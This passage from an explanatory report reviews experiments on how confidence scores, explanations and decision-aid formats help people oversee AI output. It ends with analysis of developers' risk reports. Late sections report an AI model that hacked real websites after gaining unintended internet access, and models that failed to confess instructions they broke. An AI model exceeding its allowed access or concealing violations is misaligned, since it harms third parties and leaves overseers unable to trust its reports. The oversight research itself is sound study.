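| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

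Only the groups that saw a confidence score or the AI's accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than the group without AI. They also scored slightly higher than the AI's own 80%, which is rare in such experiments. They scored 3.5 and 2.5 points higher than the group that saw only the AI's answer, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way.

Reporting overall accuracy probably helped so little because the figure was the same for every case. It raised the odds of following the AI by about the same factor whether the AI was right or wrong, which suggests that people became more willing to accept its answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

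The summary by Gurney and colleagues leaves out that the confidence score worked at least as well as similar-case accuracy. The claim about confident mistakes is also misleading, because both displays made people more likely to follow such mistakes than seeing the AI's answer alone. For example, a 2.8-fold rise in the odds would take someone from following 80% of confident mistakes to 92%. Similar-case accuracy increased this tendency less than the confidence score did, but the difference was not significant.

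Both displays still helped overall because the AI was confident in only four of its eight mistakes across the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that the other four mistakes came with a low confidence figure. The same displays could easily make decisions worse with a system that is more often confident when wrong.

To calculate similar-case accuracy, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's errors. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the display showed the share of each group that the first model had classified correctly. A developer who copies this method should measure accuracy on cases outside the training data, because the first model correctly classified 90% of the people in its training data but only 80% of others.

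Participants who saw the more detailed displays did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on a system from experience with it rather than from explanations. That is plausible here because participants received feedback on every case. An overseer who rarely finds out which approvals were mistakes may learn much less.

### Marks inside an answer

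*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ratings of a whole answer, its reasoning steps and its individual words. The 192 participants, most of whom had a university degree, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web.

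One group saw no information about uncertainty, and a second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red. The values of *d′*, which measures discrimination, are calculated from the average agreement rates.

| Where participants saw uncertainty | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | *d′* |
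|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 48.3% | 17.3% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 44.9% | 23.4% | 0.60 |
| Reasoning steps | 48.1% | 18.0% | 0.87 |
| Words | 42.7% | 11.4% | 1.02 |

Marking doubtful words made people more willing to accept the AI's answers. They agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty marked. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so most of the change was in their threshold for accepting an answer. No display significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly, and the differences in *d′*, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, are small enough to be chance.

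How the researchers calculated the word marks may help explain this. A language model writes text in pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%, their geometric mean is 71%, so the display shows an uncertainty of 29%. This figure measures how hard the word was to predict, not how likely the claim is to be false. The display can mark a harmless word because "usually" and "often" had similar probabilities, yet leave a wrong dose unmarked because the model gave it a high probability. Readers may then assume that the unmarked text is safe.

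Some participants used the shaded words to decide what to check, and others found them distracting. The experiment can't show that the level alone made the difference, because each display also estimated and visualized uncertainty in its own way.

### What readers think a score is about

Readers may not know which level a score applies to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence scores. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. If an answer contains 20 claims, "85% confident" means there are probably no errors if it is the chance that the whole answer is right, but three errors if it is the share of claims that are right.

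One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between interpretations during the same interview. A report could prevent some of this confusion by using a full sentence, such as "About 85 in 100 answers like this one contain no errors."

The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a confidence percentage, sources, sources plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing extra. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small difference given that the percentages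 shown were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low.

The type of indicator had a small effect on trust, which was slightly higher with confidence labels or sources than with percentages. This effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, as expected, since they no longer needed an indicator to judge it. Trust fell most when an answer with high confidence turned out to be wrong. Participants rated one screenshot and made no decision based on it, so these results are weak evidence of whether the indicators would help people reject wrong answers.

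### A number or an explanation

Unlike a single probability, an explanation gives the overseer steps to examine. Cohen and colleagues compared the two on visual puzzles and logic questions, with 20 students in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Task and support | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
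| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

In the puzzles, neither recovery nor accuracy differed significantly across the kinds of AI support. Cohen and colleagues did not report a direct test of the difference between 37.5% and 16.2%.

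The advantage of explanations in the logic questions is better established. In a direct comparison, people who read explanations gave significantly more correct answers than people who saw probabilities. The evidence on recovery is less clear because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error.

The quality of the information may explain why the results differed. In the logic task, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities did little to warn readers of errors. Its explanations were in words, like the questions, and readers could follow the argument and look for a flaw. In the puzzles, readers had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes. The probabilities there came from another model and were more spread out.

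People didn't fully use the information in those puzzle probabilities. Cohen and colleagues considered a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants. However, the researchers calculated this after the experiment from the same answers, so the rule might do less well with new people.

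Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not change people's overall accuracy. Much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

### Explaining the uncertainty itself

If an explanation of the answer can persuade people too easily, an explanation of the AI's doubts might be safer. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes an experiment on this idea, also reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The 208 participants saw eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. A small language model judged each claim true or false, and participants chose whether to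 use its verdict or do more research. They could open two evidence documents for each claim.

Everyone saw the model's certainty as a percentage. One group saw only that figure, another also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted with each other.

| What participants saw | Wrong verdicts not used | Right verdicts not used | *d′* | Participants who opened all the evidence |
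|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 64.5% | 27.2% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Certainty and explanation of verdict | 60.5% | 23.9% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Certainty and explanation of uncertainty | 67.9% | 28.6% | 1.03 | 55% |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts or how confident they were in their own decisions. The values of *d′* were almost identical. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing or contradictory.

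The certainty figure was easy to misread. The model called the windmill claim false with "31% certainty", which a reader could take to mean a 31% chance of being right. The opposite verdict would then be more likely. The researchers had derived the figure from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divides its probability between "true" and "false". On a common version of this scale, an even split scores 0% and complete certainty 100%, so 31% corresponds to a probability of about 82% for the chosen verdict. Explaining the sources of doubt doesn't correct this misreading.

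### When a detailed report replaces a check

In the fact-checking experiment, people who read an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar effect with their diagram of reasoning steps. People who saw it searched the web for 24.7% of questions, versus 34.2% for people shown no uncertainty information, and they were more likely to report relying on the AI. They also followed fewer links, but the size of that drop is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It gives an overall rate of 31.8% for the diagram group, but rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which cannot average to 31.8%.

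Checking fewer answers saves time if people skip the ones least likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 had a 1% risk of error and 40 had a 16% risk. If a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes 50, checking every answer takes 100 minutes. Skipping the 60 safer answers reduces the total to 70 minutes on average, including the time spent checking the other 40. Skipping 60 at random raises it to 250.

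The diagram seems to have led people to skip mostly the less useful searches, although Villavicencio and colleagues reasonably warn that such a display may take the place of outside checking. People shown the diagram searched the web for only 15.7% of the questions the AI got right, but for 33.9% of those it got wrong, which is about as often as the group without uncertainty searched overall. In the fact-checking experiment, too, people who opened fewer documents judged the verdicts about as well as the others.

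Those explanations may have been unusually safe to rely on, because the researchers had reviewed and lightly edited them. In ordinary use, a model may misquote its evidence or repeat a mistake from its answer in its explanation. An outside source can reveal such a mistake, but a more detailed report from the same model may only make it more convincing. The danger is greatest with confident mistakes. Behzad and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow these when they saw a score for each case.

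A designer can reduce this risk by making outside evidence easier to reach. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that the paper cites, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. A quicker check is also worth making when a fault is less likely. If evidence on the page cuts a check from one minute to twelve seconds, and a missed fault wastes fifty minutes, the lowest chance of a fault that justifies checking falls from 2% to 0.4%.

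## Do the results of patient decision aids carry over to people who oversee AI?

Trials show that patient decision aids greatly improve people's understanding of their options, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the format of the numbers. In AI oversight, the system that produces the risk figures may also be failing itself, a problem patients rarely face.

### What a decision aid contains

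A decision aid describes the options and their likely outcomes, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. They can use it alone or with a doctor. For example, an aid about early prostate cancer could give the chances of survival and of incontinence after surgery and with regular monitoring, then ask patients how much each outcome matters to them.

To test an aid, researchers randomly assign some people to receive it and others to receive usual care. Usual care can mean a general leaflet, a summary of a medical guideline, information on another topic or nothing.

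The 2024 update of the Cochrane Collaboration's review, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, covers 209 trials with 107,698 people facing 71 different decisions. The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | With an aid, compared with usual care | Trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged risks accurately | 1.94 times as many (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 7,796 |
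| Knowledge, out of 100 points | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | 25,492 |
| Made a choice that matched their informed values | 1.75 times as many (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 9,377 |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 4,348 |
| Regretted the decision | No clear difference | 22 | 3,707 |

The 1.94 is a relative figure, so if 30 in 100 people judged the risks accurately with usual care, about 58 in 100 would do so with an aid and about 42 would still misjudge them.

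The reviewers have high certainty in all of these results except the one on values, which they rate as moderate because only 21 of the 209 trials had results for it. That result also comes closest to measuring whether people made a good decision, so the evidence is weaker for the most important outcome, as it was in the experiments on single formats.

Trials of patient decision aids test each aid as a whole. People given an aid may see probabilities that the other group never sees, in a clearer layout and next to questions about their values. Any of these differences could explain why they understand the risks better. A company would have the same problem if it compared a full written assessment of its coding agent with a bare "approve" button. It might learn that the assessment helps, but not whether "7 in 100" works better than "7%".

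### When only the format changes

A fact box is a simple table that shows what happens to people with and without a treatment. In *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension*, Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023) showed 227 people in Berlin a fact box about antibiotics for acute bronchitis. One group saw the outcomes as counts, another as percentages and a third as bar charts. All three groups did almost equally well on questions about the exact figures and their meaning, and found the boxes similarly readable and helpful.

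This pilot study had no planned sample size, and between 12% and 18% of the answers to the knowledge questions were missing, so it could easily have failed to detect a small difference.

Layout may matter more than the way each number is written. Aubertin and colleagues cite two studies of fact boxes. In an experiment by Brick and colleagues, people understood a topic better from a fact box than from ordinary text, even six weeks later. A trial by McDowell and colleagues found no difference between fact boxes with numbers and fact boxes with graphics. For an AI report, these results suggest putting the error rates for flagged and unflagged outputs in a small table before choosing between percentages and counts.

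*Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2024) also reports two experiments comparing formats. In both, women who had never had breast cancer were asked to imagine choosing a treatment after surgery for it. In the first, 219 women saw ten-year survival rates for three options as blocks of text, a bar graph or an icon array.

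| | Text | Bar graph | Icon array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered all three questions on the main message correctly | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Answered all four questions on exact numbers correctly | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Would choose hormone therapy and chemotherapy | 62% | 56% | 68% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference in understanding, 42% versus 30%, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The text was also a strong comparison, because the designers had arranged it in three clear blocks, one for each option.

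In the second experiment, 282 other women read the survival rates in text, but the information they got about side effects varied. Some saw a plain list, while others also saw how common each effect was, in numbers or in a picture, with or without a description of the effect. Women's understanding of the information and their choice of treatment did not differ significantly between versions.

Women who saw the picture without descriptions rated the risk of hormone therapy at 6.4 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for women who saw only the list. The list gave no probabilities, so the difference comes from content as well as format. A developer who lists an AI agent's possible failures without saying how often they happen may likewise make them seem more threatening.

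The picture without descriptions also made women with low health literacy (difficulty understanding medical information) feel better informed than other women, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.9, but it did not give them an advantage in understanding.

van Strien-Knippenberg and colleagues planned the experiments to detect medium-sized differences. They point out that the usual recommendation to add pictures rests on small to moderate effects, so pictures could still help a little.

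### What the standards recommend

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards collaboration publishes advice for people who write decision aids. Nine experts updated its 2013 guidance on numbers (Trevena and colleagues) in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021). We can compare the new version's main recommendations with the evidence in earlier sections.

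| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Give numbers, not just words | Strong. People interpret the same word very differently. |
| Avoid the 1-in-X format | Strong evidence that it makes risks seem larger |
| Use the same denominator throughout | Moderate to strong evidence that it makes calculation easier |
| Do the arithmetic for the reader | Fits the drone experiment, in which students checked less needlessly when they knew how often silence meant safety |
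| Be careful with ranges | Mixed results for perceived risk and worry |

Under the standards, authors should also name the reference class and the period a risk covers, and use the same period for every option where possible. A coding agent could follow this advice in its report by writing "In the past month, 7 in 100 database changes like this one contained an error."

Two or three experts wrote each part of Bonner and colleagues' paper from their own knowledge of the field, without searching the literature systematically. Bonner and colleagues acknowledge that this method could not establish how strong the evidence was overall. They cite experiments in which risks seemed larger as frequencies than as percentages, but a later systematic review by Ancker and colleagues found no such difference between percentages and rates per 100.

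The standards reject the 1-in-X format partly because an aid should not push patients towards one option, and that aim may not suit every overseer. How much risk is acceptable to a patient depends on the patient's values, so nobody else can say that the patient is too cautious. But an organization can often work out roughly which AI outputs deserve a check, and so judge whether a format leads people to check too few or too many.

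### How overseers differ from patients

| | Patient with a decision aid | Overseer of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Usually one | Often hundreds |
| Who lives with the result | Mainly the patient | Often customers, patients or colleagues |
| Time | Often days | Often seconds |
| Preparation | New to the decision | Can train for the task and practise it |
| Source of the figures | Usually studies of earlier patients | Often the AI system itself |
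| A good decision | Fits the patient's own values | Catches faults without wasting much effort on sound output |

Frequencies are more meaningful to overseers than to patients because overseers make the same kind of decision many times. Bonner and colleagues observe that a patient has only one life and will either have a side effect or not, so "7 in 100" doesn't describe anything the patient will personally experience. Someone who approves 100 AI outputs, each with a 7% risk of error, can expect about seven errors, and can learn from them if they find out which outputs were wrong.

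Overseers who make many decisions also have less time to read about each one. Cochrane found that using a decision aid during a consultation made it 1.5 minutes longer on average. That is little time to add to a decision about surgery, but over 200 permission prompts it would add five hours to an overseer's work. Few overseers could give each prompt the attention that a patient gives a decision aid, so a format that works only when read carefully may fail in such a job.

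Giving a risk as a range may be less of a problem for overseers than for patients. The standards for patient decision aids warn that people tend to avoid options with uncertain probabilities, which could unfairly put patients off a treatment. An overseer who distrusts a range can usually check the AI's output, which takes little effort and settles some of the uncertainty.

The most important difference between patient decision aids and AI risk reports is probably where the figures come from. A decision aid normally reports what happened to other patients, whereas an AI system may estimate its own chance of error. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, cites experiments that link language models' overconfidence to greater reliance and more mistakes. A clearer format makes a poor estimate easier to understand and possibly easier to believe. Trials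 of decision aids cannot test for this effect if every participant receives sound figures.

Some obstacles to oversight are unrelated to how risks are reported. Duke Health's *Comment* on medical AI describes four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A patient with a decision aid can normally refuse a treatment, so the aid mainly has to supply knowledge. A doctor who has two minutes per case, or who needs a manager's permission to overrule the AI, will gain little from a clearer risk report.

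### Physicians with a failing AI

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve the output of medical AI, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Two recent papers tested how well physicians review AI output when it is wrong. Neither compared report formats, but both show problems that a report format would have to overcome.

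Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

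Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. They accepted 42% of the AI's answers on those last ten, since all of its answers were wrong and there were only two possible answers. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it.

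Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers expected this to help, but it did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though that gap could be chance. The group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, but its confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that some physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

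The accuracy figure was out of date by the second set of recordings, so participants needed a new figure, and presenting the old one in a different format could not have helped. If the AI had still been wrong only 4% of the time, it would have made four or more errors in about one of every 2,300 sets of ten cases. Anyone who knew the right answers could therefore have detected the fault quickly.

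An individual physician often doesn't learn the right answer until much later, if at all. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to track a system's performance across many patients. A report could then show the system's recent accuracy and include a warning when it drops. The decline in the experiment was unusually fast, and participants had no other information about the patient, so a real failure might look different.

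### When physicians do see the results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 105 and 118 participants, who had all described themselves as doctors on an online research platform. Each participant saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient, and after each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered.

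The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug did nothing. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct for both |
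|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels strongly influenced both treatment and ratings. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, so medical training seems to have done little to reduce the labels' influence. In the first experiment, participants' views of the AI's reliability and their feelings about AI in general had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

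Participants were wrong to believe the labels, but the mistake was more reasonable than it looks. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Even if the participant saw both groups recover at the same rate, the margin of error on the difference would be about 28 percentage points, so the drug could still have worked better for one group. Participants also knew nothing else about the disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been a sensible response to this uncertainty.

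The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to justify, because participants left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and most of those recovered too. The "highly sensitive" group's average rating of 67.6 is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Some participants may have rated the drug by that rate alone and ignored the patients who recovered without it.

A fact box would show the physicians the missing comparison: "70 in 100 recovered with the drug, and 70 in 100 recovered without it." The researchers did not test this, but it is a promising use for a decision-aid format. Similarly, an overseer who remembers that an AI's warnings often preceded a failure could benefit from a table that also counts the failures without a warning. The overseer would not have to remember or add up single cases, which seems to be where the physicians went wrong.

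### Explaining what the figures mean

Overseers may also need help to interpret an unfamiliar score. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) tested this with 205 online workers and Information Tracer, a tool that measures how a web page spreads on social media, for instance by counting the platforms where people share it. Participants used these figures to judge whether someone was promoting a page as part of a coordinated misinformation campaign.

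The experiment drew on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember both the exact details of information and its general meaning, or gist, and mostly base their decisions on the gist. All participants read how the tool calculated its figures. Half also read a page called "The Bottom Line" about what the figures implied, for example that a high score for spreading across platforms might indicate a campaign, and that most pages score 1 or lower.

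Each participant judged one of three pages. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from −3 to 3, that their page was part of a campaign. These values were calculated from the published differences.

| What the tool's figures indicated | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Possible campaign | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Definite campaign | 0.2 | 0.6 |

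The explanation roughly doubled the gap between the ratings of the first and last pages, from 1.0 to 2.0 points. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but no single page's rating changed significantly. Ratings rose for some pages and fell for others, so participants seem to have become better at telling the pages apart, not just more suspicious.

The explanation did not help people distinguish a possible campaign from a definite one. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, because gist is often just "some risk" or "no risk". That may be enough for an overseer deciding only whether to look more closely, but it is less useful to one choosing between checking an output and rejecting it.

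The result also can't be attributed to format alone, because the extra page included guidance on using the figures, which the basic instructions lacked, and gave people more to read. The "right" answers came from the tool's own figures, so the experiment shows that people followed the tool's evidence better. It doesn't show that they would notice if the tool were wrong.

Teaching people about the limits of an AI system may help with that second problem. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) compared three kinds of support: the AI's recommendations alone, the recommendations with a display of the AI's uncertainty, and both with guidance on what people and the AI are each good at. Adding only the display improved neither the decisions nor people's understanding of the AI. With the guidance, people were significantly better at relying on themselves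 when they should, and overall performance improved to some extent.

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* reports that people are consistently poor at knowing when to delegate to an AI, which may explain why the display alone did not help. A short lesson such as "The system often misses faults in database changes, which you can find by running this test" gives people a way to check the system's work when they doubt it.

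### Who benefits from a better format?

People with weak number skills have the most to gain from clear risk reports. Bonner and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% of adults across 23 developed countries can do only simple operations such as counting, sorting and basic arithmetic. People with lower numeracy tend to overestimate risks, and framing, mood and labels influence them more. In one experiment, describing the quality of care as "poor" or "excellent" led people to use the figures more, and made less numerate people rely less on their mood.

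But a new format doesn't always close the gap between more and less skilled readers. Natural frequencies helped students with higher numeracy more than those with lower numeracy. In the first Dutch experiment, women with higher health literacy understood the main message better, and neither pictures nor text removed their advantage. Printing the answer will probably help less numerate readers more than giving them an easier calculation would.

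Education shows a similar but weaker pattern. In the fact box study, people with less education knew fewer of the exact figures than people with more education when they saw percentages, but not when they saw counts. For the bar charts, Aubertin and colleagues report a gap in their results section but say in their discussion that there was none. Only 8 to 16 people in each group had left school with a lower qualification, so these comparisons are very uncertain.

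According to Bonner and colleagues, good number skills lead to better decisions mainly among people who are confident in those skills. In the Information Tracer experiment, participants who scored higher on a numeracy test or felt more confident in their ability found the tool easier to interpret, and those who found it easier were also better at telling the pages apart. However, Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that numeracy affected performance in their study, where the difficulty and type of case seemed to matter more.

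Companies should be wary of using experience as a substitute for testing these skills. In the Information Tracer experiment, people who reported more experience with data science had lower numeracy scores and made more mistakes when copying the tool's figures, yet rated their own mathematical ability more highly. The researchers did not verify the reported experience, so some people may have exaggerated it.

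Doctors are generally more numerate than the public, but Bonner and colleagues note that a substantial share still struggle with basic statistical ideas. Experience made no difference among Schlicker and colleagues' 48 participants, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The forensic clinicians who kept more patients in hospital after reading "20 of every 100" were also experts in their field. The standards recommend testing a format on the people who will use it. For AI, that means testing it on programmers, doctors and other overseers as they do their usual work, with some wrong outputs among the right ones.

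## Who chooses the format of an AI risk report?

The wording of an AI risk report usually comes from the model itself, its developer or the organization that uses it, sometimes under a regulator's rules. Several of these parties benefit when the overseer accepts the model's output, and they can encourage acceptance through the format without writing anything false. In a medical experiment, by contrast, the researcher who sets the format has nothing to gain from the patient's choice.

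### Choosing among true statements

The writer of a risk report has a lot of freedom in how to describe an incident. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during a test and hacked real websites in three incidents. A writer could truthfully report that "the AI hacked real websites three times" or that "99.998% of the time, nothing was hacked". The second version will probably alarm fewer readers, and neither gives the chance of a hack in the overseer's own setting.

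Suspicious readers can undo some of this. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers assume a seller is hiding the worst, the seller does best to disclose everything. By the same reasoning, an overseer who reads "under 10%" would assume the risk is 9.9%. But this works only if readers know which facts the reporter has, and someone who answers 200 permission prompts has little time to reason this way.

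### When the model reports on itself

Training on people's ratings seems to make models less likely to express doubt, and it may also harm their calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the model before and after the final stages of training, which included such ratings. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy averaged 0.7 percentage points before those stages and 7.4 points after them. The final stages involved more than ratings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

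A model's wording also leaves out information contained in its internal probabilities. Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently find these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. A developer could therefore have software convert the internal probability into a number or phrase by a fixed rule, instead of leaving the wording to the model. For open-ended answers, the developer can ask the model afterwards whether its answer is true, and use the probability it assigns to "true".

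Another remedy is to change what training rewards. Steyvers and Peters cite 2024 work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who had one model answer questions while a second played a listener. The first model scored well when the listener accepted its right answers and rejected its wrong ones. In a test with human readers, this training cut the number of wrong answers they accepted by 47%, while they accepted right answers about as often as before. The readers were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones, an improvement that training on approval alone does not reward.

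OpenAI used similar reasoning for its confessions, in which a model lists the instructions it broke. The researchers rewarded each confession only for honesty, so admitting a failure never lowered the score for the answer. The 4.4% rate of unconfessed violations is easy to misread because it is a share of all test cases, including those where the model complied. If the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, but if it did so in a tenth of them, the figure rises to 44%. An overseer who reads "complied" needs to know the chance that this verdict is false. Assuming the model never confesses to something it didn't do, that chance is about 8% in the first scenario and 5% in the second.

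### Words for catastrophe, numbers for speed

Developers tend to give numbers for what they can measure and describe the risk of catastrophe in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models in September, places them above one threshold for chemical and biological weapons and below the next. The lower threshold means that a model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. The higher one means that a model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", but the summary doesn't quantify that uncertainty.

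OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which again leaves the reader to decide how much help is meaningful. The framework does give a number for AI that improves itself: one sign of the "Critical" level is that OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

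Anthropic also gives numbers for the speed of its research, but they are hard to compare. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of "at least" 1.5 times from one of the company's system cards and about 1.7 times from another. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) The first figure is a minimum and the second is an estimate, so both could describe the same pace.

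Verbal probabilities are harder to interpret when an argument combines several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a certain kind of hidden, severe misalignment is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence, two of which make the misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these phrases mean 20% and 35%, and that each line alone would lower a reader's estimate from 50% to that figure. If the four lines are independent, together they lower the estimate to about 2%. If they all rest on the same underlying facts, it stays near 20%. Without numbers and a statement about independence, readers can't check the step to "very unlikely" and have to trust it.

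The overall verdict has the same weakness. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". It dropped the word "completely" for Claude Opus 4.6, and readers can't tell whether the change meant anything. In August, the company changed its verdict to "low", citing increased uncertainty after cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, its detailed claims still pointed to "very low". One word therefore had to express both the size of the risk and doubt about the estimate. A range such as "probably 1 in 1,000, but possibly 1 in 100" would show them separately.

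Developers also choose the thresholds. In the same August report, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and new biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first change acceptable but worries that the second threshold now covers only one route to such weapons, the replacement of scarce experts. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger grounds to do so, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. After such a change, "below the threshold" can mean different things in two successive reports.

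### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's wording more closely than most readers can. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research and development (R&D). It also thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

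*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

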